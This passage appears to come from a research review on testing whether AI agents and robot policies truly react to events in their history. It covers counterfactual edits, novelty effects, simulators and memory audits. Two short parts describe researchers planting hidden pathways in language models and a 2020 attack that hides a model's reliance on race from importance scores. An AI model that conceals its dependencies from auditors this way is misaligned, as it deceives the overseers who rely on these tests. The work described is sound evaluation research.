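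A biologist may care less about any particular model. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional method recovered more of the 40 because it also gave credit to genes that the model did not use, relying on similar ones instead. Chen and colleagues add that the two methods agree when the inputs are independent.

Whether a robot reacts to an alarm is a question about the robot, so by this reasoning impossible histories are appropriate for testing it. But the loan experiment is weak evidence about the novelty problem because it used logistic regression, which gives each feature one fixed weight for familiar and unfamiliar applicants alike. Unlike a neural network, such a model can't have a separate rule for strange inputs.

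Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), two of whom had made the causal argument with Janzing, propose a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They still set inputs by hand but discard any combination that lies outside the data. The method works when two inputs are strongly related but sometimes occur apart, for instance if the lamp's bulb occasionally fails and the experimenter counts those cases as part of the data. In the original corridor, the method discards every history with only one of the two events, so all three policies receive 0.45 for each event, as with the conditional method.

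### Right answers through unused pathways

More recently, Grant and colleagues studied when strange activity inside a network makes a test misleading. They call a departure from natural activity harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, and pernicious if it produces the behavior through a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that an edit reveals how the network normally works, but not the claim that the edit changes the output.

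They built a tiny network to illustrate this. It assigns inputs to class A or class B, and one of its three internal units is inactive for every natural input. They added the average difference between the two classes to inputs from class B, a common way to test whether that difference controls the decision. Both inputs switched to class A, as expected, but one switched only because the normally inactive unit had become active. An experimenter looking only at the output would have counted both switches as confirmation that the difference controls the decision.

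In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether the size of a departure can identify such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' behavior. Liu and Chen then edited the models' internal activations about 1.4 million times. Switching the pathways off showed which results had depended on them.

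Among edits that produced the expected answer, Liu and Chen scored how well distance from natural activity identified those that had worked through a planted pathway. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because edits that worked through a planted pathway were closer to natural activity than the others. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. They suggest that a small push may be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one. If the same is true of edited histories, a familiarity score can't show whether a changed action reflects a learned reaction.

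A second test by Liu and Chen worked better. They forced later neurons back into the range they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or more when a pathway had pushed individual neurons out of range. But when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

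They also applied the test to the models without planted pathways. With standard editing methods, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their natural range. When they searched for edits while excluding the direction that normally carried the answer, the rate rose to about 30% in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the choice between "is" and "are". The low rate for standard methods gives some support to tests that edit the input history. However, the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual. An alarm without a lamp is also an unusual combination of ordinary parts, so it could well produce activity that this measure misses.

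### When unfamiliarity hides a reaction

The sceptic's argument concerns changes that look like learned reactions but aren't. Unfamiliarity can also make a real reaction look smaller or disappear.

The drift that Kang and colleagues found could cause both errors in the corridor. Suppose that on any impossible history, the robot's probability of leaving moves halfway towards the blind guess of 0.10. A robot that has learned to follow the alarm normally leaves with probability 1 when it hears it. If the experimenter inserts only the alarm into a quiet recording, that probability falls to 0.55, so the experimenter measures a direct effect of 0.55 instead of 1. If the drift were complete, the measured effect would be only 0.10.

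Now suppose the robot has learned to follow the lamp and ignores the alarm. If the experimenter deletes only the alarm from an alarm recording, the lamp remains, so the robot should still leave with probability 1. The drift lowers this to 0.55, so the test gives a direct effect of 0.45 even though the robot ignores the alarm. The same response to novelty that hid nearly half of a real reaction in the earlier test creates a false one here. Novelty could similarly hide a language model's reaction if the model disregards inserted text because it would never have written that text.

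Someone can also hide a reaction on purpose. Taufiq and colleagues describe a 2020 attack on models that relied entirely on a sensitive attribute, such as race, for realistic inputs. The attackers changed only the models' outputs for unrealistic inputs, and importance scores that use such inputs then showed the attribute as having no effect.

Frye and colleagues produced a similar result with a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. They present this as a hidden dependence on sex. The network may instead have switched to other inputs related to sex, in which case zero was the correct score for the sex input itself.

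The lamp policy is a similar case, since the alarm's direct effect on it is 0 although its total effect is 1.

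## Making the edit inside a simulator

Suppose the corridor is a computer simulation. To delete the alarm, an experimenter can pause the program at step 3, switch off the simulated alarm and resume the program. Under its usual rule, the lamp then stays dark at steps 4 and 5. The robot receives observations from the changed corridor, and the difference between its action at step 6 and its original action at that step is the alarm's total effect.

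*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) provides copies of three Atari games in which an experimenter can pause at any frame, export the game's state, change it and resume play. The state is the set of values from which the program draws the screen, such as the positions of the enemies.

### What the simulator repairs

The simulator draws each frame from its current state, so an edited frame has no splice marks, and later frames show the consequences of the edit. The robot also chooses its own actions from the edit onwards, which avoids the mismatch that arises when someone inserts a pedestrian into a recording and the recorded car drives on at full speed.

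The simulator leaves everything before the edit unchanged. In the original corridor this is harmless, because the alarm sounds at random and silence at step 3 is always possible. But if smoke always set off the alarm and the robot had seen smoke at step 2, switching the alarm off at step 3 would produce a history that could never occur in that corridor.

An edit can also miss part of the state. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the enemies appear to follow a fixed timetable. Tosch and colleagues point out that if an experimenter moves an enemy but leaves the timetable alone, the enemy jumps back to its scheduled position. An agent that carried on as before might then seem to ignore enemies, even though the edit had barely changed the game. Tosch and colleagues therefore also ran tests with enemies whose movements depend on their current positions.

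Direct effects remain hard to interpret. To produce an alarm without a lamp, the experimenter has to change the corridor's rules, for instance by disconnecting the bulb. Every frame will look right, but the robot never trained under those rules. If the experimenter adds an alarm to a quiet episode this way, the alarm policy and the oddity policy will both leave, as they would after a crude splice.

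### A legal position that the agent has never seen

In Amidar, the player earns points by walking along the lines of the board, and each segment fills in the first time the player covers it. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the normal starting board and then started it on a board with one segment already filled. The same rules apply to this board, and the player starts at least as close to finishing it, but the agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward. When they filled between one and four segments, the agent mostly stood still.

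Witty and colleagues call such a starting board unreachable because no sequence of actions leads to it from the normal start. A history that begins with it could not occur in the original game, but the program can still run from it.

Agents that trained on boards with filled segments earned 77% of what the original agent earned on the normal board, so most of the original agent's loss came from its training rather than from the difficulty of the altered boards. The alterations that lowered its reward most also produced the internal activations furthest from those in training. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much on altered boards.

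The original agent's actions clearly depended on the filled segment. But its training had never rewarded standing still when a segment was full, so standing still looks like a response to novelty, even though the edit was made to the game's state and not to its picture.

### Atrey, Clary and Jensen on editing game states

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argued in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that explanations of an agent's behavior should be tested by editing the game's state. They were responding to the use of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Many methods find these parts by blurring, masking or recolouring pixels, which produces images the game would never draw.

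Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behavior. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They distinguish three kinds of intervention, which the corridor can illustrate:

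| Intervention | What changes | Corridor example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The input, but neither the state of the world nor the concept under study | Add static to the recording at step 3 |
| Semantics-preserving | The input and the state, but not the concept under study | Mirror the corridor, and keep the alarm |
| Fat-hand | The input, the state and, unintentionally, other things that matter | Cut the power, which silences the alarm but also turns off the lights |

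Deleting an alarm deliberately changes the concept under study. If the deletion also changes something else relevant, it becomes a fat-hand intervention. A semantics-preserving edit leaves the concept intact, so a policy that has learned the concept should respond the same way before and after the edit.

Their best-known test uses Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A player can clear a column of bricks to make a tunnel, then send the ball through it to hit many bricks from behind. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and researchers had inferred that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall and its tunnel sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have remained about as prominent in the saliency map. Instead, it became less prominent when the wall moved left and more prominent when the wall moved right. Moving the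 ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

This experiment measured saliency, so it doesn't show what the agent would do. Tosch and colleagues tested the behavior directly by removing every brick but one from a column, timing how long an agent took to hit the remaining brick, and repeating this for each brick in the wall. The agent cleared one central column very quickly and a few nearby bricks somewhat more slowly, but took about the same time to hit each of the others. It sent the ball to predictable places however they arranged the bricks. These results are evidence against the claim that agents in general learn to aim at tunnels, though each experiment examined a single agent.

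In Amidar, saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost constantly. To test whether the agent used the score as a guide, Atrey and colleagues fixed it at one value, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. All four edits changed the agent's total reward, usually because it died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly hurt its performance. The score's saliency hardly changed, so the maps gave little indication of which edits would matter.

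The agent's play therefore depended on the displayed score, which a human player could ignore. But novelty could explain much of why the agent played worse. Although the simulator drew every digit correctly, the score in a normal game of Amidar never counts down or jumps at random.

Atrey and colleagues also thought enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, distance had no significant effect on the object-based saliency of any of the five.

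They warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because these agents can memorise. Traces of one edit could affect the agent's response to the next. To avoid this, an experimenter can restore both the simulator and the policy's memory to the same saved state before each edit.

### LIBERO-MAX

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to simulated robot arms on a much larger scale. Each of its 8,000 cases is a pair of runs with the same task, starting state and random seed. In the first run, nothing unexpected happens. The second run repeats the first run's actions until the gripper first comes near a chosen object. The simulator then changes one thing, and the policy continues from there. Both runs have the same history up to the change, whereas a test of memory would compare different histories that lead to the same current state.

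The eight types of event, with 1,000 cases each, are moving the target object, moving its destination, shifting the camera, changing the lighting, adding noise to the images, recolouring the scene, adding five irrelevant objects and placing an obstacle in the robot's way. Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen policies, and the events lowered every policy's success rate, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target caused the largest drop for eleven of them.

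The size of the loss depends on how we count it. SmolVLA lost the fewest percentage points, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of runs without an event, and 56.1% of those successful runs failed when an event was added. MolmoAct2 succeeded in 80.3% of runs without an event and lost 20.8% of those successes. A few runs succeeded only with the event, which partly offsets the losses in the average.

A simulator can still produce strange histories at the moment of the edit. Zhang and colleagues used a program to check that objects had valid support, stayed visible and did not collide, but they acknowledge that some changes happen abruptly. For example, a target might jump to a new place between consecutive frames, which no real object could do. Having a simulated hand push the target would avoid this problem but add another event to the history.

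The events in Zhang and colleagues' work also last until the end of the run, so the policy can still see the moved target or the new camera view when it chooses its next action. A test of whether the policy uses its history could return the camera to its original position before the policy chooses. Zhang and colleagues suggest temporary events as an extension.

### Why a fall in success is not a reaction

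If the simulator moves a cup and the robot reaches for the place where it used to be, the robot fails without having reacted at all. Let $Y(a, w)$ be the success rate when the robot carries out actions $a$ in world $w$. Let $a_0$ and $w_0$ be its actions and world without the event, and $a_1$ and $w_1$ its actions and world with it. Then

$$Y(a_1, w_1) - Y(a_0, w_0) = \underbrace{Y(a_0, w_1) - Y(a_0, w_0)}_{\text{the world changed}} + \underbrace{Y(a_1, w_1) - Y(a_0, w_1)}_{\text{the actions changed}}.$$

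Moving the cup can lower the robot's success rate by making its original actions fail, and the robot's reaction can recover some of that loss. Suppose the robot normally succeeds 80% of the time, and would succeed 5% of the time if it repeated its original actions after the cup moved. If it succeeds 45% of the time when it can react, its success rate is 35 points lower than normal but 40 points higher than it would be without the reaction. An experimenter can measure the two effects separately by replaying the original actions to the end in the changed world.

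Camera shifts, lighting changes and image noise alter what the robot sees but not where anything is, so the original actions would work as well as before. If the simulator and the policy are exactly repeatable, any run that fails only because of such an event must contain a changed action. A fall in success then shows that the policy's actions depend on the event.

Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when the simulator added noise to its images. This noise is a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' sense, and the policy would have kept every success if it had acted as it did without the noise. The drop doesn't show a learned reaction, and is more plausibly a response to unfamiliar images.

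An unchanged success rate is also ambiguous. Changing the lighting altered the success rate by less than one percentage point for nine of the fourteen policies. These policies may not have reacted to the change, or they may have moved differently and still finished the task.

Sometimes the edit makes success impossible. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 different angles and found that the agent never scored when the ball started horizontally. No player could have scored, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reduces this problem with more than 224 edits to over 33 Atari games, most of which make the game simpler. People should do at least as well on the simpler versions, so an agent's lower score there is unlikely to come from added difficulty,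 though it could still come from unfamiliarity.

An experimenter who compares only the first action after an event could find no difference because the policy has not yet received a new image. Many robot policies choose a batch of actions from one set of images and carry out several of them before receiving new images. After an event in LIBERO-MAX, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ carried out a median of two actions chosen before the event, and Cosmos-Policy carried out a median of seven.

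### The same camera view from the start

A policy could fail after a camera shift because the view changes during the task, or because it can't work from the new view at all. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues ran three policies on the same 1,000 cases under three conditions. The camera stayed in its normal place, started in the new place, or moved there partway through the task.

| Policy | Normal view | New view from the start | New view midway |
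|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

X-VLA lost 55.8 points when the view changed midway, and 66.9 points when the view was new from the start and nothing changed during the task. The unfamiliar view is therefore enough to explain most of the loss from the midway change, without a failure to cope with sudden change. HiMem-WAM succeeded in 68.8% of the same cases from the new view, so the cases were still feasible, and X-VLA's failures probably reflect what it had learned.

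X-VLA did better when the view changed midway than when it was new from the start, because it had already made progress from the familiar view. In 106 cases, it succeeded with the normal view and with the midway change but failed with the new view from the start. In 74 of those failures, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object. HiMem-WAM had 59 such cases and failed to get that close in only two, so reaching the object was rarely the problem.

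Subtracting one condition from another doesn't isolate the effect of the sudden change. When the view changes midway, the robot also spends less time with the new view, has fewer steps left after the change and passes through different positions. More direct evidence comes from 84 cases where a policy succeeded with the normal view and with the new view from the start, but failed when the view changed midway (2 for X-VLA, 48 for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 34 for HiMem-WAM). In 13 of them, the policy had no old actions left to carry out when the view changed, so outdated actions can't explain every failure. Some of the 84 failures could still be due to chance, because a policy that succeeded once in each of the other conditions might not do so reliably.

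HiMem-WAM's success rate hardly changed when the camera shifted midway, but 66 runs went from success to failure and 67 from failure to success. If the policy and simulator are exactly repeatable, the new view changed the policy's actions in at least those 133 runs. Repeating the runs without moving the camera would show how many outcomes change anyway.

Zhang and colleagues also tested X-VLA with smaller camera shifts. At a quarter of the original shift, its success rate was 36.0% when the new view was present from the start and 51.7% when the view changed midway. At half the shift, the rates were 7.0% and 29.1%. Success fell as the view moved further from normal, as we would expect if unfamiliarity caused the drop.

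Another experiment helps distinguish failures caused by unfamiliar input from those caused by missing information. On 300 cases with image noise, Zhang and colleagues used a simple program to clean up the images before X-VLA received them. X-VLA's success rate after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, while its success rate without noise stayed almost the same, so the loss due to noise fell from 26.0 to 19.3 percentage points. The program worked only from the noisy images, so it could not recover information that the noise had destroyed. The additional successes must have come from presenting the remaining information in a form X-VLA could use.

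### Regenerating the later history without a simulator

Many policies act where no simulator exists, such as in a hospital. The experimenter can then use a model of what causes what to regenerate the later history. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

$$X_i = f_i(\text{causes of } X_i,\; U_i).$$

The noise $U_i$ stands for every influence the model doesn't describe. To regenerate an episode, the experimenter works out what noise would have produced the recording, applies the edit, and uses the model with the same noise to predict what follows.

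Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so its next position is $x_{t+1} = x_t + 1 + u_t$. If it moved 0.9 metres at step 4, the slip was $u_4 = -0.1$. The regenerated episode without the alarm includes the same slip, so the robot's position matches the recording while the lamp stays dark. A fresh episode would have a different slip, and the robot might react to that instead.

A simulator with saved random numbers does the same thing without inferring the noise. But the edit must not change the order in which the program uses those numbers. If sounding the alarm uses one random number, deleting the alarm gives every later event a different number than it had in the original run.

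### Several causal models can fit the same data

The slip is easy to infer because each position corresponds to exactly one value of the noise. When the outcome is one of several categories, it doesn't correspond to a single noise value. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that even knowing all the probabilities doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular episode.

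Their numerical example has four outcomes, which here can be the colours of a lamp. Suppose the experimenter makes the alarm quieter, which changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Red | Amber | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Quieter alarm | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The recording shows an amber lamp. One causal model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns ranges to the colours in the order red, amber, green, blue. Amber originally covers 0.25 to 0.50, so the number must have been in that range. With the quieter alarm, the same range belongs to green, so the model predicts that the lamp would have been green.

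Another model assigns the ranges in the order red, amber, blue, green. Amber again covers 0.25 to 0.50, but with the quieter alarm that range falls within blue. The two models give the robot different histories, but no amount of data could distinguish them because both give the correct probabilities for both alarms.

The prediction of green is odd, because the quieter alarm makes green less likely and leaves amber's probability unchanged. To exclude such cases, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that they call counterfactual stability. If the recording shows outcome $i$, the edit can change it to outcome $j$ only if

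$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the edit. In other words, the probability of the new outcome must have grown by a larger factor than that of the recorded one. For amber this factor is 1, for green 0.83 and for blue 2.5, so amber can change to blue but not to green.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome its own noise $g_j$, drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the highest total:

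$$Y = \arg\max_j \left(\log p_j + g_j\right), \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j),$$

where each $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The experimenter can draw many sets of noise, keep those that produce the recorded outcome, and apply the new probabilities to them. In the lamp example, the lamp stays amber with probability 0.77 and turns blue with probability 0.23.

Counterfactual stability is a reasonable assumption, but experimenters can't test it with data. The choice of model matters less for averages, because all three models give the same proportion of each colour after the edit over many recorded episodes. It matters when an experimenter claims what the robot would have done in one particular episode. The choice also matters in simulators, since two programs with identical probabilities could turn the same saved random numbers into different colours.

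### What the causal model leaves out

Oberst and Sontag also show how a learned model can mislead. They simulated 1,000 courses of treatment for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. From these records they learned a model that left out the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and used it to find a new treatment policy. A discharge counted as +1 and a death as −1. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the model estimated an average reward of 0.81 for the new policy, compared with 0.31 for the recorded treatment. In the original simulator, the new policy's true average was −0.27.

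To find out why, they regenerated individual patients' histories under the new policy. In 10% of the records, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would have saved them. In one of these cases, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no information about glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge.

A model of the corridor could fail in a similar way if it had no link from the alarm to the lamp. Deleting the alarm would then leave the flashes in the regenerated history, which is the contradiction that regeneration was meant to remove.

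### Changing earlier causes too

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that an ordinary causal intervention changes nothing upstream of the edited variable. Silencing an alarm that smoke always sets off therefore produces a contradiction, because the smoke remains. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes an alternative that keeps the causal laws intact and changes earlier conditions until those laws produce the edited event. In the alarm example, the experimenter would remove the smoke, and the alarm would stay silent.

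The new history is possible, but it differs from the original in both the alarm and the smoke. A robot that turns away from smoke would therefore act differently even if it ignored alarms. Avoiding the contradiction has turned the edit into what Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention.

The edited event may also have several possible explanations. If smoke detectors occasionally fail, the alarm could be silent because there was no smoke or because the detector was broken. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) handles such choices by drawing the new background conditions from a distribution that depends on the original ones. For testing the alarm, a broken detector is the better choice because it leaves the smoke in place. But if detectors almost never fail, the robot is unlikely to have trained on smoke without an alarm, and it may again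 be reacting to novelty.

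## Comparing two possible pasts that lead to the same present

One comparison in the corridor uses only possible histories. It pairs an episode that has both the alarm and the lamp with a quiet episode, and both end in the same view at step 6. If the robot should leave after an alarm, it should leave in the first episode and carry on in the second. An experimenter can give the policy each history in turn and check whether it chooses correctly both times.

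Because both histories are possible, a policy that reacts only to contradictions has nothing to react to. But the comparison measures only the total effect, so it can't show whether the robot used the alarm or the lamp.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen built the Counterfactual Memory Audit on comparisons between possible pasts that lead to the same present. The audit tests both whether a robot policy's memory changes its movement and whether that memory leads it to the right choice.

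### Building a pair

Two histories form a pair if the task's own motions could produce either one, they end in an identical current input, and they require different actions. Most of the audit uses two simulated tasks from *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to require memory.

In Put Back Block, a robot moves a block from its tray to the centre, presses a button and must then return the block to its original tray. Once the block is in the centre, the image no longer shows where it came from. In Swap Blocks, the robot exchanges two identical blocks in three moves, using an empty tray. As *MemBodied* (2026) explains, the same layout can occur partway through one swap and at the start of another, so the image doesn't show how much of the swap remains. A policy without memory pressed the completion button too early in 41 of 50 runs.

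Zhang, Xiang and Chen use two different pasts that lead to the same present, and verify that the current input is the same in both. These histories contain no splices, unlike the edited videos of Yin and colleagues.

The main policy tested is Mem-0, which Chen and colleagues introduced with their benchmark. It stores features of the image from the start of the current sub-task, called the anchor, and features of the most recent images. Because Mem-0 generates its movements from random noise, Zhang, Xiang and Chen use the same random seed for both histories in a pair, then repeat the comparison with other seeds. In Put Back, two histories and three seeds give six actions per pair.

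Each action is saved and scored under both pasts. Suppose the block starts in tray 1 in one past and in tray 2 in the other. A movement towards tray 1 is correct under the first past and wrong under the second, although the scene looks the same in both when the robot starts to move.

### Four measures

Call the two pasts $A$ and $B$, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the actions the policy produces from them with the same seed. *Sensitivity* is the average distance between these actions:

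$$S = \text{average of } d(a_A, a_B).$$

It is above zero whenever the history changes the movement at all, whether or not the change is useful.

*Correct choice* is the share of actions that head for the branch their own past calls for, such as the right tray. An action that doesn't clearly favour either branch counts as ambiguous. The audit also reports a signed score, which subtracts the share of wrong choices:

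$$F = p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{wrong}}.$$

A policy that always takes the same branch is right under one past and wrong under the other. It has $p_{\text{correct}} = 0.5$ and $F = 0$ whichever branch it takes, so always going to one tray can't raise its score.

*Physical value* compares how well the actions work in their own worlds with how well they work when exchanged. If $V(a, w)$ is the value of carrying out action $a$ in world $w$, then, up to a constant factor,

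$$U \propto V(a_A, A) + V(a_B, B) - V(a_A, B) - V(a_B, A).$$

If memory doesn't change the action, the terms cancel and $U$ is zero. A positive value means each action suits its own past better than it suits the other past.

*Reliability* is the share of pairs in which every action is correct, under both pasts and with every seed. A Put Back pair counts only if all six choices are correct.

### Every action changed, but not every choice was right

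| Measure | Put Back (64 pairs) | Later Swap decision (24 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Sensitivity | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Signed score | 0.529 | 0 |
| Physical value | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 | 0 |

In Put Back, Mem-0 used its memory to choose better than a fixed habit would. The signed score implies that about 20% of its choices were wrong and about 7% ambiguous. Fewer than a third of the pairs were fully reliable.

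The errors were concentrated in cases where tray 3 was correct. Mem-0 chose the correct tray in only 11.5% of those cases, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% for trays 0, 1 and 2. Zhang, Xiang and Chen found the same pattern in a held-out set of pairs. They never moved the trays, so they can't say whether the position of tray 3 caused the failures.

The 72.9% average is misleading on its own because Mem-0's errors were clustered. Mem-0 was reliable for some pasts and nearly always wrong for one. If every choice had an independent 72.9% chance of being correct, only about 10 of the 64 pairs would have been fully reliable, but 20 were.

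The Swap decision comes after the robot has grasped and lifted a block. The history changed the movement slightly more on average than in Put Back, but never changed the branch. The physical value was slightly negative, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to −0.008, so the changes in movement did not help.

Before the robot lifted the block in Swap, memory also changed the actions, but all of them were ambiguous, so testing only that moment would not have shown whether the policy was going to choose correctly. After the lift, Mem-0 took the same branch under both pasts, however large a margin Zhang, Xiang and Chen required before counting a movement as a choice. The overall pattern in the Put Back results also held when they varied the margin and scored movements of different lengths, from 5 to 30 commands.

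### A changed action and a warranted one

Suppose the corridor robot keeps moving after an alarm, slightly more slowly, but never leaves. An experimenter who compares speeds will find a difference in every pair, but the robot hasn't made the choice that the alarm calls for. The later Swap decision is another example. A change in action therefore doesn't show that the policy reacted correctly, even when both histories are possible and random variation can't explain the change.

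A changed action could be systematically wrong. If a robot returned the block to tray 2 when it came from tray 1, and vice versa, its sensitivity would be high but its signed score would be −1. A change is warranted only if it goes in the right direction, so the experimenter has to specify the correct action for each past before running the test.

Some tests show only that a policy's decisions depend on its memory. *M²-WAM* (2026) replaced a robot's memory during a Put Back task with a snapshot from at least 32 steps earlier in the same episode, leaving the current input unchanged. It concluded that stored history changes decisions. The test supports this conclusion, but it can't show whether the policy uses its memory to choose the correct tray, because an outdated snapshot doesn't specify a different correct tray.

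In *Chameleon*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot's choices follow changes to its memory. The robot adds seasonings and has to remember which ones it has already added. With the original memory, its choice matched the relevant stored record 93% of the time. When they replaced that record, the choice matched the replacement 87% of the time. Removing the record lowered accuracy to 40%, while removing irrelevant records left it at 90%. These averages are strong evidence that the stored record guides the choice, but they don't show how often the policy was right with both versions of the same episode.

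The answer can differ between tasks for a single policy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MomentMem*, edited the images that a robot policy had chosen to store, and counted how often it switched to the target that the edited image called for:

- When they exchanged two colours that showed where to place cubes, it switched in 7 of 7 cases.
- When they moved a remembered beacon, it switched in 6 of 8.
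- When they changed the pattern on a card that the robot had to match to a box, it switched in 0 of 10.

In the third failure, the policy had stored the patterns it needed to compare but had not computed which ones matched. A simple classifier could identify the individual patterns from the policy's internal features 99% of the time, but another could pick out the matching box only 40% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing.

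In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) edited the memory of a robot that had to remember a colour, and counted how often an edit turned a success into a failure or a failure into a success. Replacing a record with one showing a different colour, which matters to the task, changed 14.2% of outcomes. Replacing it with one showing the same colour, which doesn't matter to the task, changed 13.1%, and altering the stored numbers by the smallest possible amount changed 11.9%. Exact repeats changed no outcomes. Most of the sensitivity therefore had little to do with which colour the record contained.

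The policy in that test performed close to chance. The robot also saw the colour again before acting, so it may have had little reason to use its memory. Luo and colleagues also tested a simple program that uses written records to pick a drawer. All 401 of its decisions changed when the records contained a different fact and none changed when the fact was the same, as expected of a warranted response.

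### Replacing the history during ordinary runs

The main audit uses constructed pairs and tests only the start of the robot's movement. Zhang, Xiang and Chen therefore also paused ordinary Put Back runs at an event chosen without regard to the outcome, changed only the memory, and let the robot finish. They included a second policy, BridgeVLA++, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed to distinguish stages of a task that look alike. Its memory consists of an anchor frame and selected past images.

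Restoring a run's own history, the equivalent of a self-swap, barely reduced success. BridgeVLA++ succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and Mem-0 in 47 of 48. In the one failure, the robot chose the right tray but failed physically.

They then gave each run a donor history in which the block had come from a different tray. Neither policy succeeded in any of its 48 runs, and the robot headed for the donor's tray every time. As with the conflicting memories in *T2Mem*, confusion alone can't explain such a consistent result.

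In a separate set of Mem-0 runs, clearing the memory instead of replacing it reduced success to 5 of 24 when done early and 6 of 24 when done late, about what random choice among four trays would give. The robot's first sustained movement was towards the donor's tray more often after the donor history than after clearing, by 58 percentage points at the early event and 67 at the late one. Much of the change therefore came from the content of the donor history, not just from the disruption of replacing the memory.

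These runs also show that an early test can miss a reaction. Every first movement at the early event was ambiguous, but all 24 runs with each kind of history later went to the tray their memory indicated. At the later event, when the robot grasped the block in the centre, 21 of 24 first movements already pointed to that tray. BridgeVLA++ had a similar result on the constructed pairs, where memory changed its actions but all 96 were ambiguous. Someone who scored only those actions might have concluded that memory didn't guide the model's choices.

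Mem-0 needs its memory to complete many Swap episodes, even though that memory did not determine which branch it took at the later decision in the constructed pairs. Zhang, Xiang and Chen erased the memory partway through 36 episodes and let it refill from new observations. The policy then succeeded in 6 episodes, compared with 26 in undisturbed runs. Restoring the original anchor raised the number of successes to 20, as did restoring the entire memory. The anchor takes up 4,096 bytes, about 1/31 of the memory.

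### An irrelevant detour and policies with known answers

Two pasts that differ in the block's original tray may also differ in the robot's route, and the policy could be reacting to the route. To check this, Zhang, Xiang and Chen added one of two mirror-image detours to each past in 48 Put Back pairs, neither of which changed which tray was correct. Mem-0 chose correctly 75.3% of the time with one detour and 75.7% with the other, and the effects on choice and physical value fell within limits the researchers had set in advance. This rules out a large influence from these two detours, but other irrelevant differences could still affect the policy.

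They also ran the audit on policies whose behavior they already knew. A hand-written controller that always takes the branch its history calls for got a signed score of 1 and was correct under both pasts in all 48 pairs. When they used the same action for both pasts, the signed score and the physical value were both zero. The arithmetic guarantees this second result, so it confirms only that they computed the measures correctly.

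A harder test applied the audit to two simple memory policies on a task where later information updates or interferes with earlier information. Both policies had positive average scores, but the audit detected individual failures that the averages would have hidden. One policy acted against its history in 21.7% of cases and the other in 10%.

### A physical robot

Zhang, Xiang and Chen repeated the audit on a two-armed robot with retrained versions of Mem-0. One task was Put Back. In the other, Repick, the robot had to select an object it had previously seen someone or something else lift. Each task had eight pairs and 32 runs.

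| Result | Put Back | Repick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct target | 6 | 8 |
| Chose the wrong target | 6 | 6 |
| Made no clear choice | 19 | 17 |
| Mixed or other | 1 | 1 |

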